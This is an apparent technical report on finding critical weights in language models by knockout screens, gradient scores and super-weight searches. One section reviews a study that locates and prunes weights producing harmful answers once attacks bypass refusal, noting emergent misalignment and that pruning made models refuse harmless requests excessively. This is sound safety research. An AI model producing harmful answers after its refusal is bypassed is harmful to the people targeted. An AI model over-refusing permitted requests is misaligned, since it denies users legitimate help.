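If exactly one tile is critical, binary search finds it much faster than testing tiles one by one. The experimenter knocks out half of the tiles together. If the behaviour fails, the critical tile is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. Each test halves the candidates, so 21 tests are enough for 1,581,056 tiles, because 2²¹ is about 2.1 million. Another 12 tests find a single critical weight among the 4,096 in the tile.

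Removing half of a model's weights ruins it, whichever half it is, so a practical search has to start with groups small enough that most of them are harmless. Suppose a typical group of 1,024 tiles can be removed without affecting the behaviour. The model contains 1,544 such groups, so finding the critical group takes at most 1,544 tests, and finding the tile within it takes ten more. At three seconds per test, the search takes at most about 78 minutes, while knocking out each tile separately would take about 1,300 hours.

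The search can miss important tiles when their effects cancel. If zeroing tile A lowers the score of the right answer by 3 and zeroing tile B raises it by 3, a test of both together shows no change, and the search discards the group that contains them. Testing A with a tile that has no effect would have shown a drop of 3. Repeating the search with new random groups nearly always separates such a pair, because two given tiles fall into different groups of 1,024 more than 99.9% of the time. But when many tiles have small effects in both directions, every group contains some cancellation, and the tiles need individual tests.

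### Covering the prompts

A screen that covers all the weights can still miss effects if its prompts are too narrow. When Hu and colleagues gave Zephyr 21 questions on international law, more than a third of its 224 matrices produced no hits, including every matrix in layers 23 and 27. In their other experiments, with prompts that asked for code or descriptions, every matrix produced at least one hit. From the law questions alone, a reader could have concluded that layers 23 and 27 were idle. Part of the difference comes from the readout, because a one-letter answer changes less easily than a text of 150 tokens.

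The number of prompts needed depends on how specialised the unit is. If a unit matters on a fraction q of all prompts, a screen with m randomly chosen prompts includes at least one of those with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a unit matters on 1% of prompts, seven prompts have about a 7% chance of including one where it matters. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 prompts. With that many prompts, screening every tile in Llama 2 7B with both extreme values would take about 790,000 GPU-hours at the assumed speed.

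Running the model on a fixed text is a more efficient way to cover many contexts. One pass through 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 predictions to compare, whereas a multiple-choice question may give only one. The predictions must be compared position by position, because a large change at 20 positions nearly disappears in an average over 2,000.

The intact model must also be able to handle the prompts. Huang and colleagues tested three models on a reasoning task in languages such as Haitian Creole. The intact models averaged 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%, and weight faults during prompt processing lowered the average only to 55.2%. A model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so a lack of hits on such a task doesn't show that the weights are unimportant.

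### Interactions between units

Even with every weight and a wide range of prompts, a screen that alters one unit at a time can miss units that matter only together. The interaction between two units A and B is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

Here E is the change in the readout, as before, so a loss of performance is negative. Four invented cases show what different values mean:

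| Relation between A and B | E(A) | E(B) | E(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Backups for each other | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Two steps of one process | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Opposite contributions | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A screen that removes one unit at a time misses backups, because either unit can compensate for the loss of the other. If two units carry out different steps of the same process, removing either one produces an effect, and adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. Units with opposite contributions don't interact, but a halving search can miss them because their effects cancel when both are removed together.

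Llama 2 7B has about 1.25 trillion pairs of tiles. Knocking out each pair once, at three seconds per knockout, would take more than a billion GPU-hours. Testing larger units is more manageable. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and knocking out each of those pairs would take about 440 GPU-hours. Some functions have more than one backup, so knocking out pairs can miss them, but larger groups of heads soon become too numerous to test.

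### Self-repair

Transformers often compensate for the loss of a part, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its output, sent straight to the unembedding, adds to the predicted token's score. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets the rest of the model respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers may also need the missing output.

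McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The score usually fell by less than the layer had contributed, because later layers compensated. When the replaced layer was an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation explained the most variance in the changes at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92%. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as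 the cause.

Self-repair is less regular for individual heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested models of several families and sizes, mostly on a million tokens each. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head raised the score above its original level.

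Part of this repair involves no backup at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, in a model where no later part responds to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

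Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so normalisation alone offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. They tested one head in a small model on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head's output increased the scale on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 91%, so knockout screens are especially prone to this problem.

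Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of repair in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They used the task from Li and Janson's experiment, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and measured the margin, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. After they zeroed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 of the lost margin. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the leading name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from the net response of all the other heads and MLPs, and about 0.14 from normalisation.

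Self-repair also occurs after weights are changed. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. A screen that recorded only the margin would have missed about two-thirds of the damage.

The amount of repair can depend on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin. In the 410-million-weight model, the remaining heads made up for all of it, and the margin ended slightly above normal. In the 12-billion-weight model, the margin was still 0.38 below normal. The small model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so they can restore much more of it by subtracting less. On this task,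 at least, screens of small models are more likely to miss important heads.

### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Removing all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

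Their method tests every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main component is removed, so any score based only on the intact model can fail to tell them apart. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the 94% to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how badly the model is damaged.

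This approach is practical even for tiles. After a full screen of Llama 2 7B, the experimenter could remove one hit permanently and run the screen again, which takes another 1.6 million knockouts instead of a trillion. But the first screen has to produce a hit, and if two units are perfect backups for each other, neither is a hit and nobody knows which to remove. The method's success on this well-studied circuit may also be atypical. In 12 further tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

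A halving search can find a pair of backups if a group contains both. Removing the whole group then causes a failure, but removing either half alone does not. The experimenter keeps the first half removed and searches the second by halves until one tile is left, then keeps that tile removed and searches the first half the same way. For a group of 1,024 tiles, this takes 18 more tests. This procedure is inferred from the definition of a backup, not taken from a source. Two given tiles fall in the same random group of 1,024 less than 0.1% of the time, so groups should combine units that might do the same job, such as heads in neighbouring layers.

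Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie dormant until something breaks. In their dose experiment on true and false statements, described earlier, 68 of 81 later components across four models responded in proportion to changes in one or two important neurons. Most of the 68 already opposed those neurons' signal in the intact model. Their opposition weakened when the signal did, which looked like repair. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for single heads on general text.

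The two accounts are partly compatible. Gong and colleagues also found that the backup heads responded more strongly with each main head removed, as expected if their response is proportional. In a screen, knocking out a component that opposes the right answer in the intact model raises that answer's score, so the screen will find the component if the readout counts improvements as well as losses. But a dormant backup shows up only after something else has been knocked out. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions they found may not hold for other parts of the models.

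### Small sets of critical neurons

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the opposite of redundancy: a few neurons that a model cannot do without. They tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Since they could not try every combination, they ranked the neurons first:

1. Feed the model a passage of 30 tokens from Wikipedia and record every neuron's activation.
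2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, and repeat this 100 times.
3. Rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average.
4. Set the top neuron's activation to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and continue until perplexity on the passage is at least ten times its original value.

The resulting sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. Perplexity on a larger sample of Wikipedia text shows how much the damage varied:

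| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Only Gemma-7B's perplexity rises by close to 20 orders of magnitude, though the paper's abstract describes a rise of up to that size in a 72-billion-weight model. Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rises by a little over three orders of magnitude, which is still enough to ruin the model. It and two other models of 70 billion weights or more scored zero on all seven benchmarks afterwards. Zeroing up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation size or by gradients did far less damage to the same three models.

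Prompt coverage hardly matters for neurons this important. Qin and colleagues found the same number of them in one model across 16 passages of different kinds, in five languages. In another model, the count was stable for passages of at least ten tokens. Most of the neurons belong to the Down matrices of the first and last layers. The paper identifies a neuron only by its layer and an index, so these may be outputs of Down, each of which goes to one residual coordinate, rather than MLP neurons in the sense used above.

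The size of the activations seems to matter more than their sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of the seven neurons raised perplexity from 5.54 to 6.09, reversing their sign raised it to 25.8, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. This resembles massive activations, which have to be large but carry little information about the text.

When Qin and colleagues zero neurons cumulatively in ranked order, perplexity stays nearly normal for the first few and then jumps. They argue that the critical neurons therefore work as a unit, but their curves don't establish this, because the last neuron zeroed may cause the jump alone. The earlier ones might be irrelevant neurons that happened to rank higher, in which case there would be no interaction and the critical set would have one member.

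Testing the neurons separately would show whether they interact, and it would take few runs. A set of three has only seven combinations to test. For the set of 45, the experimenter could zero each neuron alone, then zero all the others and leave that one intact, which takes 90 runs. If no neuron does much damage when zeroed alone but zeroing the full set ruins the model, the neurons interact. If zeroing a single neuron does nearly all the damage, that neuron is critical and up to 44 others contribute little or nothing.

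## Ranking weights by a score before perturbing them

Knocking out each weight in Llama 2 7B separately would take about 5.6 million GPU-hours at three seconds per test. A single forward and backward pass can estimate the effects of all these knockouts. Most work on single weights therefore scores all the weights first and perturbs only those with the most extreme scores. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could zero weights directly because they used small models and tested only a sample of the weights.

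### The first-order score

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight w, meaning the slope of the loss as that weight changes. A small change δ in the weight changes the loss by about δ · g. A knockout takes the weight from w to zero, so δ = −w and

predicted change in loss = −w · g

When a weight w is overwritten with the value v, the prediction is (v − w) · g. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives g for every weight at once.

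The loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a chosen text, such as the correct answers to a set of questions. A positive score predicts that zeroing the weight will make this text less likely, so the weight supports the text. A negative score predicts the opposite. Papers differ in the sign they use. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, call −w · g the weight-adjusted gradient. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use w · g, so supporting weights have negative scores there. The scores below all follow the first convention.

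For a single token, the gradient of W(i, j) is input j times the slope of the loss with respect to output i. The score therefore multiplies the weight by its input and by that slope. Even a large weight scores zero if its input is zero or if nothing later in the model uses its output. *Model-Dowser* (2026), which tries to keep models from forgetting old abilities during further training, multiplies the sizes of three similar factors. It uses the result only to rank weights, not to predict exactly how far the output would move.

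The toy model from the beginning shows how close the estimate can be. On the prompt x = (1, 2), the model gives "B" a probability of 0.657, so the loss for "B" is 0.420. The table compares the predicted and actual changes in this loss. The numbers are not taken from any source.

| Weight zeroed | Gradient | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (0.2) | 0.343 | −0.069 | −0.064 |
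| Top right (−0.1) | 0.686 | +0.069 | +0.073 |
| Bottom left (0.05) | −0.343 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Bottom right (0.3) | −0.686 | +0.206 | +0.248 |

The estimate gets all four signs and the order right, but it is too low for the largest effect by about 17% of that effect's actual size.

### Where the estimate fails

The score takes the slope of the loss at the weight's current value and extends it in a straight line to zero. If the loss curves along the way, the estimate can be badly wrong.

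Saturation is one reason a score can underestimate a weight's effect. Suppose "B" leads "A" by 10 points and a single weight supplies the whole lead. The model is almost certain of "B", so a slight change in the weight hardly affects the loss, and the score predicts that zeroing the weight will raise the loss by only about 0.0005. Zeroing it actually leaves the two answers tied and raises the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times the prediction. Scores computed on prompts where the model is nearly certain can therefore miss the weights responsible for that certainty.

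Datta and colleagues prove that the formula holds when each weight changes by a small fraction of its value, with an error that grows with the square of those fractions. A knockout changes a weight by 100%, so their proof doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate for knockouts.

Experiments by Datta and colleagues suggest that the choice of score matters in practice. They scored the weights of three models, with 3 to 12 billion weights each, on coding, mathematics and common-sense tasks, then zeroed those at the extremes of the ranking. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, reduced performance to near zero on most tasks. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did not consistently cause this collapse. Qwen3 4B was also asked how much each person gets when Greg and his three younger siblings split $20. After one set of knockouts,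 it repeated "Greg" over and over. After another, it wrote fluently but divided the money by three instead of four.

The models collapsed whether the zeroed weights had the highest scores or the lowest. Zeroing the lowest-scoring weights should have lowered the loss, according to the first-order formula, and, if anything, improved the answers. Curvature could explain the mismatch. Suppose that shrinking a weight by a fraction s changes the loss by −s + 3s². Based on the initial slope alone, zeroing the weight should lower the loss by 1. Shrinking it by a tenth lowers the loss by 0.07, but zeroing it raises the loss by 2. An extreme score can therefore identify a sensitive weight even when the score's sign is the wrong guide to whether zeroing the weight raises or lowers the loss. The evidence is indirect, though, because Datta and colleagues measured the accuracy of generated answers after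 the knockouts, not the loss.

The top-ranked weights can also cluster in one part of the model. Most of the extreme weights were in the last layer, although the average size of the scores was greatest in early and middle layers. A shortlist drawn from the whole model may therefore leave out layers where many weights have fairly high scores. Ranking the weights within each layer would avoid this.

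Scores for single weights don't measure interactions between weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) shows that, to first order, the predicted effect of zeroing a set of weights is the sum of their individual scores. If two weights back each other up, this sum can be close to zero even though removing both ruins the behaviour.

### Second-order scores and learned masks

Adding a term for curvature improves the estimate:

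predicted change in loss = −w · g + ½ · w² · h

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight. For the bottom-right weight of the toy model, this raises the prediction from 0.206 to 0.246, compared with an actual change of 0.248.

The second-order term matters most on text similar to the training data. Training moves a model towards a point where the average gradient on that text is close to zero, so the average first-order scores are small too. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, uses the curvature of the loss for each weight separately to estimate the damage. Predicting the effect of changing several weights together also requires a second derivative for every pair of weights. The full table of these derivatives, the Hessian, would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ entries for Llama 2 7B.

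Optimal Brain Surgeon, a later method, uses the whole Hessian, and versions for language models estimate a smaller Hessian for each layer. Its score for a weight is proportional to w² divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. This estimates the damage that remains after the other weights have been adjusted to compensate. A weight can therefore score low even if knocking it out without adjusting the others would do great damage, which makes the method better suited to compression than to a screen. According to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), some methods reduce the work by replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which can be computed from gradients. Computing and storing gradients for every weight still takes a lot of time and memory.

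The learned masks that Hanna and colleagues describe deal with interactions differently. A typical procedure multiplies every weight w by its own number m, which starts at 1, and keeps the weights themselves fixed. It then trains the m values to minimise

loss + λ · (sum of all m)

where λ sets the price of keeping a weight. At the end, it rounds every m to 0 or 1.

The slope of the loss with respect to m is w · g when m is 1, so the first training step uses the same information as the first-order score. Later steps recompute the slope after other weights have shrunk. If one of two weights that back each other up has shrunk almost to zero, the slope for the other grows and the procedure keeps it. But the mask marks the one it keeps as important and the other as useless, and the choice between them may be arbitrary. Learning a mask also takes many runs of the model, while the first-order score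 needs only one pass over the data.

### How many important units the score misses

*Weight Patching*, which copies a unit's weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model, offers a direct comparison between first-order estimates and exact tests. To define the instruction-following signal that a copy should restore, Sun and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference in the residual stream, at one chosen layer and token, gives a direction. For a model M and a prompt x, F(M, x) is the similarity between the model's residual stream at that point and this direction. The restoration score of a unit c is the average over prompts of

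[F(base with c copied, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

A score of 0 means that copying the unit had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the whole signal. For example, if the similarity were 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the copy, the score would be (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2.

The first-order version replaces the top of this fraction with

Σ over weights in c of (tuned value − base value) × ∂F/∂(weight)

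This is the overwrite formula above, summed over the unit, with the signal in place of the loss. The experiment computed both versions for attention heads and MLP neurons in three Llama models and compared the highest-ranked units. The run times are for three graphics cards.

| Model | Units compared | Shared by both rankings | Exact tests | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Top 20 heads | 66% | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
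| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 20 heads | 68% | 18 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | Top 20 heads | 66% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Top 1,000 neurons | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1,000 neurons | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | Top 1,000 neurons | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Llama 2 13B has about 553,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 1,000 would share only about two. The estimate is far better than chance, but a screen that tested only its top 1,000 neurons would miss half of those that matter most by the exact test. Testing the top 10,000 would take about nine hours at the same speed. The overlap doesn't show how many of the missed neurons this would recover, because they could be just below the cut-off or far down the list. Testing a random sample of low-ranked neurons as well would give an idea of how many important ones the estimate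 misses.

Agreement may well be worse for knockouts. A first-order estimate works best for small changes, and fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their value, but a knockout removes the whole weight.

Some effects also depend on several neurons together. On a task that requires writing entirely in capital letters, knocking out a fairly small set of early neurons made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. A sum of individual scores cannot predict such a threshold. Still, copying only the top-ranked 5% of head and neuron weights into the base models restored a substantial part of their ability to follow instructions. These results cover six kinds of instruction, chosen because their signal was strong enough to measure.

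### Weights that support harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues used first-order scores to find weights that support a particular behaviour. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but several kinds of attack can bypass the refusal. The study looked for the weights that produce the harmful answer once this has happened, in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. The procedure has four steps:

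1. Collect answers to 412 harmful requests from a copy of the model that no longer refuses them.
2. Score every weight on these answers, keeping the sign, and select the weights that support them most strongly.
3. Score every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and remove the highest-scoring weights from the selection.
4. Set the remaining selected weights to zero.

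Step 2 keeps the sign because weights that suppress harmful answers should stay. Zeroing those weights made the models more harmful, as the formula predicts, so the sign predicted the effect of zeroing more accurately here than in the experiments by Datta and colleagues. Step 3 ignores the sign because it should protect any weight that strongly affects ordinary tasks, in either direction. The team chose the cut-offs for both steps using separate harmful requests and a trivia test.

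The procedure zeroed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Step 2 had selected 0.004% in Llama, so if the overall range applies to that model too, step 3 removed at least three-quarters of the candidates. Removing them probably explains why the models still worked, since Datta and colleagues caused collapse by zeroing a share of weights at least ten times smaller.

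A classifier rated the answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high ratings to answers that complied and gave specific, relevant information. Under a combination of two strong attacks, pruning lowered Llama's average rating from about 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, so much of the behaviour survived in two of the three models. Across five other kinds of attack, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%.

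The selected weights affected more than one kind of harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on a single category, such as malware, excluding any requests that also belonged to the category they would test. Zeroing the selected weights substantially reduced harmful answers in other categories, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights selected for different harm categories overlapped substantially with each other, but almost not at all with those selected for answering trivia questions.

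Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. The first zeroed random weights, taking the same number from each matrix as the original selection and nearly matching its distribution of sizes. This had essentially no effect on harmful answers or general ability. That rules out the number and size of the weights as the explanation, but the random weights probably had much smaller gradients and therefore less influence on any output. The second control kept the selected weights and zeroed the next-ranked ones. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than zeroing the original selection did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, so in Llama at least, the selection looks more like the top of a gradual ranking than a distinct group.

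Factual knowledge did not separate in the same way. When the team applied the procedure to correct answers to trivia questions, factual accuracy and harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the method cannot isolate every ability. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific information. A model that has lost factual knowledge would score lower on harmful answers even if separate weights produced them.

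Training also affects how well harmful answers separate from other abilities. With a loss of at most five percentage points on the trivia test, pruning reduced harmful answers to a single type of attack by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 48% in the version without that tuning. In checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, separation beyond refusal became strong only after the stage that trains the model to prefer some answers over others.

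Pruning also made the models noticeably worse at following instructions, though their general knowledge and reasoning declined little. The pruned models refused too much, which suggests that some of the zeroed weights normally suppress refusal. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14-billion-weight model began 73% of its replies with an apology, and the larger one 46%. Excessive refusal does not explain the whole reduction in harmful answers, because the reduction persisted when the team disabled refusal.

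The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, although they often refused to do so. When the researchers bypassed these refusals, they found that pruning had lowered the quality of the explanations from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Generating harmful answers and explaining the harm therefore depend on partly different weights.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether zeroing the selected weights in only a few neighbouring layers would be enough to produce the effect. In Llama, zeroing those in a block of 16 layers lowered the harmfulness rating from 0.67 to 0.32, slightly more than zeroing the full selection did. The best range of eight layers within that block lowered it only to 0.61. If the layers' effects added up, one half of the block would have accounted for at least half of the drop, bringing the rating to 0.50 or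 lower. The effect seems to depend on the combination of weights across many layers, though part of the gap may arise because the rating need not fall in proportion to the damage.

The same procedure reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. The team selected weights using answers from a fine-tuned copy, zeroed those weights in the original model and then fine-tuned it. The pruned models learned the bad advice just as well, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other topics. Zeroing random weights of matching size did not have this effect.

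Zeroing the weights did not erase the models' knowledge of harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although many of them had the form of a useful answer without the substance. Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, because keeping only those weights and zeroing all the others destroys the model.

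## Following up a hit: the case of super weights

A hit from a full screen or a ranked shortlist shows only that changing some weights changed the output. Finding out why takes further experiments, and super weights are a good example because several teams have tested them. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for single weights whose removal wrecks a model's ability to produce text.

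### Finding a super weight in one forward pass

The search looks in the Down matrices for the weight that creates massive activations. Each output y(j) of Down is a sum of products W(j, k) · x(k). If one input x(k) and one weight W(j, k) are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly all of y(j). The weight can then be located without any perturbation:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the largest input and the largest output of Down in every layer.
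2. Find a layer where both spike.
3. Read off the position of the weight. The index of the input spike is its column, and the index of the output spike is its row.
4. Set the weight to zero and repeat until the largest spikes have mostly disappeared.

In Llama 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B, both spikes occur in layer 2 (counting from zero), at input 7,003 and output 3,968. The super weight is therefore W(3968, 7003). One caption in the paper swaps the row and the column, but the matrix has only 4,096 rows, so 7,003 must be the column.

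Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models. Most have one to three, and Phi-3-mini has six. In every model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights lie in the same row, so they write to a single residual coordinate. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, that coordinate carries massive activations. Instruction tuning left the super weights in the same positions in both models.

Unlike the first-order score, a search for spikes doesn't use the slope of the loss, so it can flag weights that produce large activations even if the rest of the model doesn't depend on those activations. Each candidate still has to be tested by setting it to zero.

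Many candidates fail that test. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the search to several mixture-of-experts models and found candidates in all of them. When Wesel zeroed the candidates, only Qwen3's model stopped producing coherent text. Its three super weights belong to the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified as super experts. Some spikes appeared only on the demonstration prompt from the original code and disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. Similarly, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing massive activations badly damaged some models and hardly affected others, with no clear way to predict which models would be damaged.

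### Removing and restoring

Yu and colleagues tested Llama 7B on seven sets of questions and on Wikipedia text.

| Llama 7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Random guessing would average about 29% on these tests, so the damaged model did only slightly better than chance. On the one test where it had to produce a word instead of choosing an answer, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

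Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone cannot explain the collapse. This control shows that most large weights are dispensable, but it doesn't match the size of their inputs, so other weights with equally large inputs might still be critical.

Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. To test whether this reduction causes the damage, Yu and colleagues left the weight at zero and restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. This is a rescue experiment, and its result can be expressed as the share of the loss that it recovers:

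rescue = (restored − damaged) / (intact − damaged)

Restoring the massive activation recovers about 43% of the lost accuracy, calculated from the table as (50.09 − 35.14) / (70.11 − 35.14). The paper's text lists the restored model's accuracy as 49.94%, which gives the published figure of 42%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation explains only part of what the super weight does.

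The true share may be lower, based on two calculations made for this report. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's score matches the intact model's to two decimal places, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721 and could be a copying error. On the other five tests, the restoration recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy. Measured by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, it recovers only about 10% of the loss.

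The rest of the damage could come through other tokens, because the super weight multiplies input 7,003 at every token in the text. Restoring the weight's contribution at each token separately would show which tokens matter.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights by factors between 0 and 3. With the best factor, average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama 7B, and by a tenth of a point or less in three other models. They chose the factor by its score on the same tests, which could account for gains this small. The experiment shows that some amplification is harmless, but is weak evidence that it helps.

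After the knockout, the models favoured common words. Over 500 prompts, Llama 7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, full stops five times and commas ten times. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues infer that super weights suppress common words. But a model that can no longer use the context might fall back on common words however it was damaged. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the knockout with another change that does equal damage.

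### A replication with two ways of choosing weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the knockouts in ten models. In five of them, they used coordinates that their results table attributes to the original paper, and all five collapsed.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on school science questions |
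|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B's accuracy stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. A screen that used only multiple-choice questions would have underestimated this hit's effect.

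In the other five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B), the team zeroed the two largest weights in the Down matrices. Perplexity changed by no more than 0.2% in any of them, and accuracy barely changed. The paper's abstract concludes that removing super weights does not cause this damage in every language model.

The two groups differ in how the weights were chosen as well as in the models, so that conclusion does not follow. Size is a poor guide because a weight's effect also depends on its input. Suppose, as an invented example, that Down has 11,008 inputs with a typical size of 0.1 and weights with a typical size of 0.02. The output is then about 0.1 × 0.02 × √11,008 = 0.2. A weight of 2, a hundred times larger than its neighbours, adds only another 0.2 if its input is an ordinary 0.1, but adds 400 if its input is 200. Ranking by size cannot distinguish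 between these cases. Qwen2.5 1.5B can do without a weight of 1.20, while the largest weights in OLMo-1B are only about 0.83.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about one of the five, Llama 3.2 1B. The MLP in its second layer produces massive activations of around 400, almost entirely through column 1,417 of the Down matrix. A super weight could well be in that column. Mao and colleagues did not zero the column's entries, and knocking out two weights chosen by size does not settle the question, so it remains open.

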